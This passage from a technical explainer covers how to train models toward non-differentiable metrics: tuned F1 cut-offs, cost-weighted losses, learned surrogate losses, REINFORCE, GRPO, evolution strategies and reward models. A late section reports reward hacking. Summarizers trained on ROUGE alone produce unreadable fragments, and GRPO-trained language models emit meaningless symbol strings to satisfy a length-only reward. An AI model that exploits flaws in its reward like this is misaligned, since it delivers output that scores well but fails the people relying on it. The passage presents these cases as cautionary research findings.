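How useful the bound is depends on the gaps, however. In the mailbox example, for each type of email, some line classifies it correctly with almost no loss, but the best single line for all types has a log loss of 0.61, so the surrogate's gap is 0.61. For the filter that flags nothing, the left side of the bound is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.30, and the right side is √1.22, or about 1.10. The inequality holds, but it only guarantees an error rate of at most 110%, which is true of every filter.

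Mao and colleagues argue that the gap is often close to zero for neural networks, which can separate most data sets almost perfectly. But they also extend the bound to training on a finite sample, which adds a term that grows with the model's complexity. They concede that this term may be large for networks with very many parameters. Making a model more flexible therefore closes the gap but requires more data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies a similar analysis to language models that learn from preferences, where the target loss counts the pairs of answers that a model ranks in the wrong order.

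### Tuning a threshold for F1

F1 needs an extra step because it is a ratio of counts over the whole data set. In the spam example, it equals twice the number of spam emails flagged, divided by the sum of the number of emails flagged and the number of spam emails. Flagging one more email with probability p of being spam adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best filter therefore flags every email whose probability of being spam is above half of the best achievable F1.

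In the earlier example of 1,000 emails with known probabilities, the best F1 was 0.71. The cutoff for flagging an email is half of that, about 0.36, so flagging the emails with a 40% chance of being spam improved F1 but flagging those with a 1% chance did not.

Koyejo and colleagues derive a similar formula for the best cut-off on other metrics that are ratios of weighted sums of true and false positives and negatives. But the best F1 is unknown before training, so they find the cut-off by trial:

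1. Split the labelled data into two parts.
2. Train a classifier on the first part with a loss that yields probabilities, such as log loss.
3. Use it to estimate a probability for every example in the second part.
4. Try each of those probabilities as the cut-off, and keep the one with the highest F1 on the second part.

They compared this procedure with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on four datasets. For datasets with several classes, the figures are averages over the classes.

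| Data | F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 | F1 with a tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of scenes | 0.395 | 0.689 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Web pages | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| Reuters news, topics with at least 1 positive example | 0.515 | 0.498 |
| Reuters news, topics with at least 100 | 0.968 | 0.967 |

Tuning helped a great deal on the photographs but slightly hurt on the rare news topics, possibly because a topic with one or two positive examples offers very little evidence for choosing a cut-off.

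*Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) notes that the procedure requires solving an ordinary classification problem only once, and that developers can decide afterwards how heavily to weight different errors. If a company decides that false alarms matter more than it thought, it can move the cut-off without retraining the model.

But changing the cut-off does not change the classifier's ranking of the emails. The log-loss filter for the mailbox ranks emails with no links as slightly more suspicious than the spam. Its best cut-off flags everything except the newsletters, for an F1 of 0.50, while flagging every email with a link would score 0.86. Mao and colleagues give a simulated example with two features, where the best line for a version of F1 points in a clearly different direction from the line that ordinary training finds. Changing the cut-off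 cannot correct this because it shifts the line without turning it.

### Turning a ratio into a sum of costs

Their alternative, METRO, builds the metric into the training loss. It rests on a short piece of algebra. Write the quantity to be minimised as N(h)/D(h), where D(h) is always positive, and let λ be the lowest value that any classifier in H reaches. Every classifier then satisfies

N(h)/D(h) ≥ λ.

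Multiplying both sides by D(h) and rearranging gives

N(h) − λD(h) ≥ 0.

N(h) equals λD(h) exactly when h reaches the lowest ratio, λ, so minimising the ratio is the same as minimising N(h) − λD(h). Unlike the ratio, this difference adds up over examples, so developers can train on it in batches. If the difference is at most η, the ratio is within η/D(h) of its lowest value.

To apply this to F1, which is better when higher, set N to −2TP and D to 2TP + FP + FN. If F is the best achievable F1, λ is −F and the difference becomes

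F(2TP + FP + FN) − 2TP.

Missing a spam email instead of catching it raises the loss by 2 − F, and a false alarm raises it by F. If F is 0.7, a miss adds 1.3 and a false alarm adds 0.7. With exact probabilities, these penalties give the same cut-off as before. Flagging an email that has probability p of being spam lowers the expected loss when p(2 − F) exceeds (1 − p)F, that is, when p is above F/2.

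The difficulty is that λ is unknown until someone has found the best classifier. Mao and colleagues prove that the lowest possible value of N − λD is positive when the guess for λ is too low and negative when it is too high, so a binary search could find the right value. Real data give only a noisy estimate of that sign, so in their experiments they used a simpler procedure:

1. Choose a grid of values for λ.
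2. For each value, work out what each kind of right and wrong answer costs.
3. Train a classifier on a logistic loss weighted by those costs.
4. Measure the real metric for each classifier, and keep the best one.

They took two classes from each of three image collections and trained a small neural network five times with each method. These are the average F1 scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
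|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 0.9004 | 0.9265 | 0.9676 |
| Tuned cut-off | 0.9040 | 0.9320 | 0.9679 |
| Weighted loss and tuned cut-off | 0.9185 | 0.9343 | 0.9682 |
| METRO | 0.9359 | 0.9405 | 0.9713 |

METRO came first on all three, and also on two variants of F1 that give precision or recall more weight. The evidence is strongest for CIFAR-10, where METRO's lead over the next best method is 0.017 and the standard deviations are 0.003 and 0.004. On CIFAR-100 the lead is 0.006 and the standard deviations are about 0.01, so that lead could be chance. The paper leaves more imbalanced data for future work, although rare positives are the main reason to use F1.

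METRO's loss is still a convex surrogate, and it would not fix the mailbox filter. Legitimate emails in that mailbox average 2.9 links and spam emails average 2, so the best line slopes the wrong way whatever costs are chosen.

In *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) extend the method to tasks where each item can have several labels, such as a photograph that shows both a dog and a car. Their loss is a sum over every combination of labels, and 20 labels have more than a million combinations. They prove that this sum factorises exactly, so the time to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of labels.

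They also avoid training a separate network for each λ. After each batch, the new λ is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the metric's value on that batch. This λ is only approximate, because an average of batch scores can differ from F1 on the whole set, as the batches of spam showed, but it affects only the costs. Training takes about as long as with ordinary cross-entropy. On MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs, an epoch (one pass through the data) took 14.2 minutes, compared with 14.5 for cross-entropy.

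The gains depended on how much of the network was free to change.

| Micro-F1 (all labels pooled) | Tuned cut-off | Multi-label method |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, whole network trained | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| MS-COCO, only the last layer trained | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| Reuters news, whole network trained | 0.852 | 0.863 |
| Reuters news, only the last layer trained | 0.755 | 0.778 |

This matches the theory. A flexible network can get close to the true probabilities, and a cut-off is then enough, but a restricted network must trade some errors for others, so the weight given to each kind of error matters more. The method also held up better when Mohri and Zhong deleted 20% of the positive labels from the training data, scoring 0.685 on MS-COCO against 0.651 for the tuned cut-off.

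### Training a network to imitate the metric

Some metrics have no convenient formula in terms of counts. *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026) replaces hand-made approximations with a neural network that learns to predict the metric. Neural networks are differentiable, so the prediction has a gradient.

*From Evaluation to Optimization* (2025) describes Quality-Net, which learns to estimate scores from PESQ, a standard algorithm for rating the quality of recorded speech. Quality-Net takes a degraded recording and the clean original as inputs. Engineers can then adjust a speech-cleaning model to raise the estimated score. Because PESQ is an algorithm, Quality-Net's training examples are easy to compute. Reward models similarly learn to estimate human judgements.

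A network that imitates a metric such as F1 has to take a whole batch as input. Grabocka and colleagues use one small network to summarise each prediction with its correct label, average the summaries, and pass the average to a second small network that estimates the metric. Training alternates between 3 updates of the classifier, to improve the estimated metric, and 10 updates of these two networks, to keep the estimate accurate for the classifier's current predictions.

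Their method beat a cost-weighted loss on F1 in six of nine data sets. The largest gain was on the IJCNN data set, where F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.92. On credit card fraud, where only 0.15% of examples are positive, the method did slightly worse, at 0.231 against 0.235. The imitation had to be kept up to date. When they trained it once on random predictions and then froze it, F1 on IJCNN was only 0.45. The largest data set took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

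A network that imitates a metric needs to provide useful gradients as well as accurate values. Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, trained networks to imitate the overlap between rotated boxes in object detection. The imitation was inaccurate when trained only on random boxes. Training only on the detector's own predictions made it accurate, but its gradients did not improve the detector, probably because a gradient depends on how the score changes around the current predictions, and the detector's outputs do not cover that area well. A mixture of the two gave both accurate values and useful gradients. The same technique, applied to edit distance, cut the total errors of a system that reads words in photographs by up to 39%.

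Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, drop the requirement that the loss match the metric's values. They argue that a metric's purpose is to tell better models from worse ones, so the loss only has to rank models in the same order as the metric does. If three models have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, losses of 5, 4 and 1 rank them just as well as their exact error rates do.

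They train the loss network to maximise Spearman's rank correlation between its output and the metric, which is 1 when both give the same order. Ranking is a step function, so they use a smooth approximation. They also add a penalty that keeps the slopes of the learned loss close to 1, because matching the order does not by itself stop gradients from vanishing or exploding.

| Task and metric | Rank correlation, usual loss | Rank correlation, learned loss | Metric, usual loss | Metric, with learned loss |
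|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 0.96 | 0.98 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Locating body joints, share placed correctly | 0.47 | 0.86 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Answering questions about a text, F1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Romanian–English translation, BLEU | 0.70 | 0.76 | 29.0 | 29.7 |

Training a loss to match the metric's ranking worked better than training it to match the metric's values. On CIFAR-10, the ranking loss gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for cross-entropy and 94.1% for a loss that Huang and colleagues trained to reproduce accuracy itself. These differences are small, as are most of the gains in the table, even where the correlation rose sharply.

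### Choosing among them

Log loss with a tuned cut-off is the sensible starting point for a metric built from counts. It needs only one training run, and the frozen-network results suggest that cleverer methods improve on it little when the model is flexible. A cost-weighted loss is worth trying when the model has to stay small, for instance because it must run on a phone, or when many positive labels are missing. A grid search over λ needs a training run for each value tried, so updating λ during training is more practical for large networks.

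A learned loss makes the most sense when the usual loss tracks the metric poorly. Developers can check this first by scoring a few dozen saved models on both and computing the rank correlation. A correlation of 0.96, as in image classification, leaves little room for improvement, while 0.47, as with body joints, leaves more. Trying a learned loss can take little compute, since Huang and colleagues trained theirs for image classification in only half an hour on one graphics processor.

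Adding a learned loss to the usual loss is safer than using it as a replacement. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.8% with both cross-entropy and the learned loss, 76.5% with cross-entropy alone, and 75.9% with the learned loss alone. Huang and colleagues report that with only a learned loss, the metric improves quickly at first, then improves very slowly or even gets worse. They suspect that the loss network is inaccurate on some examples.

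### Reading a mismatch from the validation curve

Developers can see a mismatch between loss and metric by plotting both on validation data, which they hold back from training. The two curves can diverge in more than one way. Here is an invented classifier on ten validation examples, at two points in its training.

| | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
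| Epoch 5 | 0.7 on eight examples, 0.4 on two | 80% | 0.47 |
| Epoch 20 | 0.95 on nine examples, 0.001 on one | 90% | 0.74 |

The log loss has risen by more than half while the accuracy has improved. One very confident mistake accounts for nearly all of the loss at epoch 20. A developer who stopped training when the validation loss was lowest would keep the less accurate model. If accuracy is the target, the developer should use accuracy to choose which version to keep.

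A loss that improves while the metric gets worse is more worrying. If the mailbox filter's training started from w = 2 and b = −2, its log loss would fall from 3.91 to 0.61 while its accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%. More training would not fix this, and the remedy is a different loss or a more flexible model. If the validation loss and the metric both get worse while the training loss keeps falling, the cause is ordinary overfitting, and a new loss is unlikely to help.

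A stalled F1 curve may only mean that the cut-off is wrong. Plotting F1 both with a fixed cut-off and with the best cut-off for each saved version of the model shows whether this is the case. If only the fixed-cut-off curve stalls, the model is still improving and the cut-off needs retuning.

The choice of metric to plot also matters. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, warn that a search or recommendation system can gain AUC by reordering items far down the list while its top results get worse. Suppose that two of ten items are relevant. If a model ranks them first and last, its AUC is 0.50. If it ranks them fourth and fifth, its AUC rises to 0.63, but a user who looks at only the top three results finds nothing relevant. Pu and colleagues find that a model that is nearly optimal on a metric that gives more weight to the top of the list is sure to have a good AUC, but a nearly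 optimal AUC guarantees much less about the top of the list.

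## Estimating a direction from scores alone

Surrogate and learned losses replace the metric with something gradient descent can use. Developers can also use the metric's own scores if they make the system's predictions, outputs or parameters random. The average score over many random draws usually changes smoothly with the parameters, even when a single score doesn't.

### Random predictions

*EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example with three data points, at −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The first two are labelled negative and the third positive. A classifier with one parameter, b, predicts positive if x − b is zero or more, so any b between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three correctly. But log loss is lowest at b = 0.7, and hinge loss is lowest from 0.75 to 1, so minimising either loss gives a classifier that labels every point negative.

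Now suppose the computer adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, to x − b before checking its sign. Each point then has some probability of being classified correctly, and the expected accuracy is the average of the three probabilities.

| b | Accuracy without noise | Expected accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| −0.09 | 66.7% | 71.0% |
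| 0.125 | 100% | 93.0% |

Moving b from −0.10 to −0.09 leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the expected accuracy by more than a percentage point, so gradient descent has a direction to follow. Expected accuracy peaks at about b = 0.125. When the developer then removes the noise, the classifier gets every point right.

With a noise standard deviation of 1, expected accuracy is highest at about b = 1.98, where the noise-free classifier again labels everything negative. With very little noise, the expected accuracy curve is almost as flat as the accuracy curve. EXACT therefore starts with a standard deviation of 10 and gradually reduces it to 0.01 for linear models and 1 for neural networks.

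With several classes, the model scores each one, and the expected accuracy is the probability that the right class has the highest score after the noise is added. Karpukhin and colleagues derived a way to compute this probability and its gradient numerically. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of classes, but it slowed the training of a large image classifier with 100 classes by only 5.5%.

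Linear models trained with EXACT had the best or joint best training accuracy on nine of ten tabular datasets. They had the best or joint best test accuracy on only six, compared with seven for ordinary logistic regression. Optimising accuracy directly therefore worked on the training data, but some of the gain did not carry over to new data. With image classifiers, EXACT came first in 7 of 12 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with a standard optimiser, it scored 96.33%, compared with 95.54% for cross-entropy.

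EXACT needs a formula for accuracy, which a compiler or a human rater doesn't provide. A more general estimator needs only scores, so it can be used in these cases. When Karpukhin and colleagues tried it on their own problem, its errors were about ten times as large as EXACT's.

### Random outputs

The general estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and let R(y) be the score of that output. The expected score is

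J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The scores don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient of J is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

No computer could add this up over every possible text. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original function divided by its value, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ln π(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y).

The gradient of the expected score is the average of R(y) ∇ln π(y) over outputs that the policy itself produces, so it can be estimated by sampling. The score R(y) is only a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. Backpropagation can compute ∇ln π(y) because the probability π(y) comes from the network.

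Suppose a policy flips a coin that lands heads with probability p = 0.6, and scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected score is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. The estimate is 1 × 1/0.6, or about 1.67, when the coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. Its average is 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1, which equals the slope.

If both scores go up by 100, the best policy and the true slope stay the same, but the estimates become wild.

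| | Estimate from heads | Estimate from tails | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1 and 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Scores of 101 and 100 | 168.3 | −250 | 1 | 42,001 |
| Either pair, minus its average score | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.17 |

The last row subtracts a baseline, here the average score, before multiplying. With scores of 101 and 100, reducing the standard error of the slope to 0.1 would take about 4.2 million flips without the baseline and 17 with it.

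The baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged. Subtracting a constant b from every score changes the estimated gradient, on average, by

b Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the last gradient is zero. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on the output being scored.

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each word, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per word. Every term gets the same multiplier, based on the answer's score. A wrong word in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest, so it takes many samples to separate the words that helped from those that didn't.

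### Getting REINFORCE to work on text

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook used REINFORCE to train systems that write headlines, translations and image captions. The usual metrics for these tasks, ROUGE and BLEU, count the short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. They are quick to compute but not differentiable. The researchers reported that plain REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 possible ten-word texts, and an untrained model has almost no chance of writing one that scores well.

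Their method, MIXER, starts from a model that already writes passable text:

1. Train the model with cross-entropy on the reference texts.
2. Continue with cross-entropy for all but the last two or three words of each text, and use REINFORCE for those.
3. Move the switch to REINFORCE a few words earlier, and train again.
4. Repeat until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

A small regression predicted the score from the model's internal state and served as the baseline.

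| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

MIXER also removed a mismatch between training and use. In cross-entropy training, a model predicts the next word of a correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Some of the gain may come from removing this mismatch rather than from optimising the metric. The choice of metric still mattered, since headlines from a model trained on BLEU scored 15.1 on ROUGE-2, compared with 16.22 for the model trained on ROUGE.

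### Letting a group of answers set the baseline

Language models are now pretrained on vast amounts of text before this kind of training, so they already produce some good answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the standard next step for reasoning models. In this method, an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

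A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. No second network has to predict the score. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the multiplier for answer i, called its advantage, as

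A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. These are the advantages in a group of 16, as in R1-Zero's training.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard question thus gets a large positive weight. The formula departs from pure REINFORCE in two ways. First, the group's average includes the answer's own score, which breaks the rule about baselines. In a group of 16, this only shrinks the average gradient by a sixteenth. Second, the formula divides by s, which has a larger effect because it changes each question's weight. In very large groups, this division multiplies a question's gradient by 2 when the success rate is 50% and by about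 10 when it is 1%.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the answer was sampled. If the limit is 20%, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. This lets developers make several updates from the same answers, which take a lot of computation to generate.

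### When every answer fails

If all the answers in a group are wrong, their scores equal the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that question, however much computing went into the answers. With a success rate of 1%, the chance that all 16 answers fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%.

| Success rate | All fail in a group of 16 | All fail in a group of 64 | All fail in a group of 256 |
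|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Questions that the model nearly always gets right are just as uninformative, for the same reason. The model learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, and which questions those are changes as it improves.

Larger groups help, but the table shows how quickly the number of samples needed rises. Developers can also start with easier questions and move on to hard ones once the model sometimes solves them. They can also give partial credit, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. Partial credit makes scores differ within a group, but it turns the reward into a proxy. A program that handles only the simple cases might pass nine tests out of ten and be useless.

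### Random parameters

An evolution strategy puts the randomness into the model's parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with a simple version:

1. Make N copies of the model, and add different random noise with standard deviation σ to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group.
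4. Weight each copy's noise by its normalised score, average the results, and move the original model a small step in that direction.

Copies that did better than average pull the model towards them, and copies that did worse push it away. The mathematics is that of REINFORCE, with the parameters taking the place of the output. If F(θ) is the score of a model with parameters θ and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average score of the noisy copies has the gradient

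∇ E[F(θ + σε)] = E[F(θ + σε) ε] / σ.

In the three-point example, adding noise to b produces exactly the same smooth curve as adding it to the predictions.

The method needs no backward pass, which saves a great deal of memory. The copies can run in parallel, and each needs to keep only the random seed that generated its noise. Each copy also needs only one score, which can be F1 on a whole data set, a metric that is awkward for methods that work through batches. Qiu and colleagues had each copy always choose the most probable word, which REINFORCE could not have learned from because it relies on randomly sampled outputs.

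### The problem of dimension

Theory gave little reason to expect this to work on a large model. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when exploring by changing parameters, but depends on the size and number of the choices when exploring by changing outputs. A random direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions is also almost at right angles to the best one, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√(7 billion), or 0.00001. Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies of the network per step, for networks with a few million parameters at most.

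Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization, an older policy-gradient method.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best policy-gradient result | Evolution strategy |
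|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All methods evaluated the same number of training examples, and the policy-gradient methods' settings were tuned separately for each model. The zero-gradient problem is worst for the smallest model. If it had a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly and only correct answers earned a reward, 97% of GRPO's groups of 30 answers would contain no correct one. An evolution strategy adds up each copy's score over many questions, so its copies are less likely to tie.

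Copies of the model can still tie if there are very few of them. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) studied runs with two copies and right-or-wrong scoring. When both copies get the same number of questions right, the step is zero. Cho and Han derived a formula for how often this happens, and its predictions were off by 0.02 on average across 12 set-ups.

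An independent comparison found much smaller differences between the methods. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks, again with 30 copies per step. On Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 78.6% and GRPO 74.5%. The evolution strategy led by 5.2 points in mathematics and by less than 2 points in both chemistry and reading comprehension. The large gaps in the first experiment may therefore be partly due to the models or to how well GRPO ran on them. In both experiments, though, 30 copies were enough to train a model with billions of parameters.

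### Why thirty copies can be enough

The most detailed explanation comes from Cognizant AI Lab, which also ran the first experiment. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, they found that all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the original at nearly every step, yet the original kept improving, so the method could not have been working by finding better copies.

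They explain that random noise vectors in so many dimensions all have almost exactly the same length, so adding noise lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Suppose the original scores 80% and the copies average 70%. A copy that scores 71% has still moved in a slightly better direction than one that scores 69%, and the weighted average uses that difference.

The averaging also cancels most of the noise. In the Sudoku run, the final step was about 11 times shorter than the distance from the original to each copy. If the damage from random movement grows with the square of the distance, as it does near a smooth maximum, this damage was about 120 times smaller for the step than for a copy. The 10-point loss in the example would then shrink to less than 0.1 points.

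Dailey and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula, which in simplified form is

expected gain ≈ αG − α²C / (2N).

Here α is the step size, G is the slope in the useful direction as measured from the scores, and C is the total curvature, or how sharply the score falls off when the parameters move. The number of copies, N, appears only in the second term, so once that term is small, extra copies add almost nothing. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

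The number of parameters enters only through C. A direction in which the score is flat adds nothing to C, so a model can have billions of such directions without slowing the search. A worst-case theorem has to allow for a score that curves in every direction. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), who include members of the Cognizant team, argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that a small set of high-curvature directions dominates improvement in fine-tuning.

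Another explanation is that the search starts from a pretrained model. Good directions from such a starting point seem common enough for a search to find, though not in every model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many random changes to a large pretrained model make it better at a given task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the test on 18 models with grade-school mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers tried 300 random changes, kept the best 20 and tested those on new questions. In 12 of the models, at least some of the 20 still helped, but the average share that did was only one in five.

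Evolution strategies may work with small populations only when the language model is already pretrained. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining a language model with an evolution strategy takes a large population. In fine-tuning, a small population seems to lower scores less for larger models. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 on mathematics problems, and the smaller population scored 0.035 lower on average for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion.

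*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" for language models because nearly all of each random change is unrelated to the task, and proposes searching a much smaller space. The paper is right about the random changes. Dailey and colleagues calculate that their model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. But the task scores show that this movement did little harm to performance on the training task, although it could harm performance on other tasks.

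### Side effects of moving so far

Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy moved the model's parameters roughly 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Most of this movement was a random walk. After learning all four tasks in turn, the model trained with the evolution strategy had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the model trained with GRPO had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

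According to Hoy and colleagues' summary, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the evolution strategy made smaller models forget much more than GRPO did, because its changes were larger and more widespread. Ba and colleagues dispute this. Their evolution strategy moved the parameters about 40 times as far as GRPO did but mostly preserved performance on tasks outside the training data. They also found that undoing most of the small changes hardly affected what the model had learned. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

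The evidence so far is inconclusive because the experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of data. A developer who uses an evolution strategy should test the model on abilities it had before training. Hoy and colleagues also found that stopping after 100 steps on each task, instead of 300, avoided sharp losses on earlier tasks.

The methods also differ in how varied the trained model's answers are. Ba and colleagues used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with the same amount of computing. They then used six benchmarks to measure how often a single answer was right and how often at least one of 32 was.

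| | One answer | Best of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO improved the model's first answer but reduced the variety of correct answers it could produce. This is probably because GRPO keeps raising the probability of answers that already succeed, which makes rarer correct ones less likely. Hayes and colleagues, also at Cognizant, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. GRPO looks like the better choice for a chatbot that gives one answer, and an evolution strategy for a system that tries many proofs and checks each one.

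### Higher scores and worse summaries

All these methods raise whatever score the developer supplies, and an early experiment on news summaries showed how badly that can turn out. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model with cross-entropy and then continued with REINFORCE, using ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, as the reward. The baseline was the score of the model's summary when it always chose the most probable word. They also trained a model on a mixture of the two objectives.

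Human raters then scored the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary. They didn't know which model had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture of both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. One summary of a report on a Formula One race began with good sentences and ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the cross-entropy model's more readable summary of the same article scored 41.58. ROUGE rewards words that also appear in the reference summary, whether or not they form a sentence.

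The gradient estimator worked, but the metric was flawed, and a more accurate gradient would only have raised ROUGE faster. Ranzato and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem two years earlier, when training on ROUGE reduced their headline-generation model's BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80.

The mixed objective worked better because cross-entropy favours text that resembles human writing over fragments. Its readability score was only 0.28 points higher than that of cross-entropy alone, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 100 articles. The fall of 2.58 points under ROUGE alone is much less likely to be chance. The mixed objective needs reference summaries, though, and someone has to choose how to weight its two parts.

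Similar failures occur in modern language models. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give concise answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the reward included a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Those trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this in any run, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the reward is harder to exploit when all the slightly altered copies of the model have to score well too. But the reward doesn't measure correctness, so if the question is to name a primary colour and the shortest correct answer is "Red", "Tan" also gets full marks.

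## Training a model to stand in for human judges

Policy gradients and evolution strategies need more scores than people can supply, and formulas that are quick to compute, such as ROUGE, can give unreadable text high scores. A reward model is a compromise in which people judge only a sample of outputs and a neural network learns from their choices to score the rest.

### Turning choices into scores

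The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Have the current policy write two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Ask people which answer is better.
3. Train the reward model to predict their choices.
4. Train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, then go back to step 1 with the new policy.

People supply choices, but the policy needs a number for each answer. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

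P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the same function that turned the spam filter's scores into probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward for the answer the person chose and r_l is the reward for the one they rejected. This is the logistic loss again, with the reward gap as the margin.

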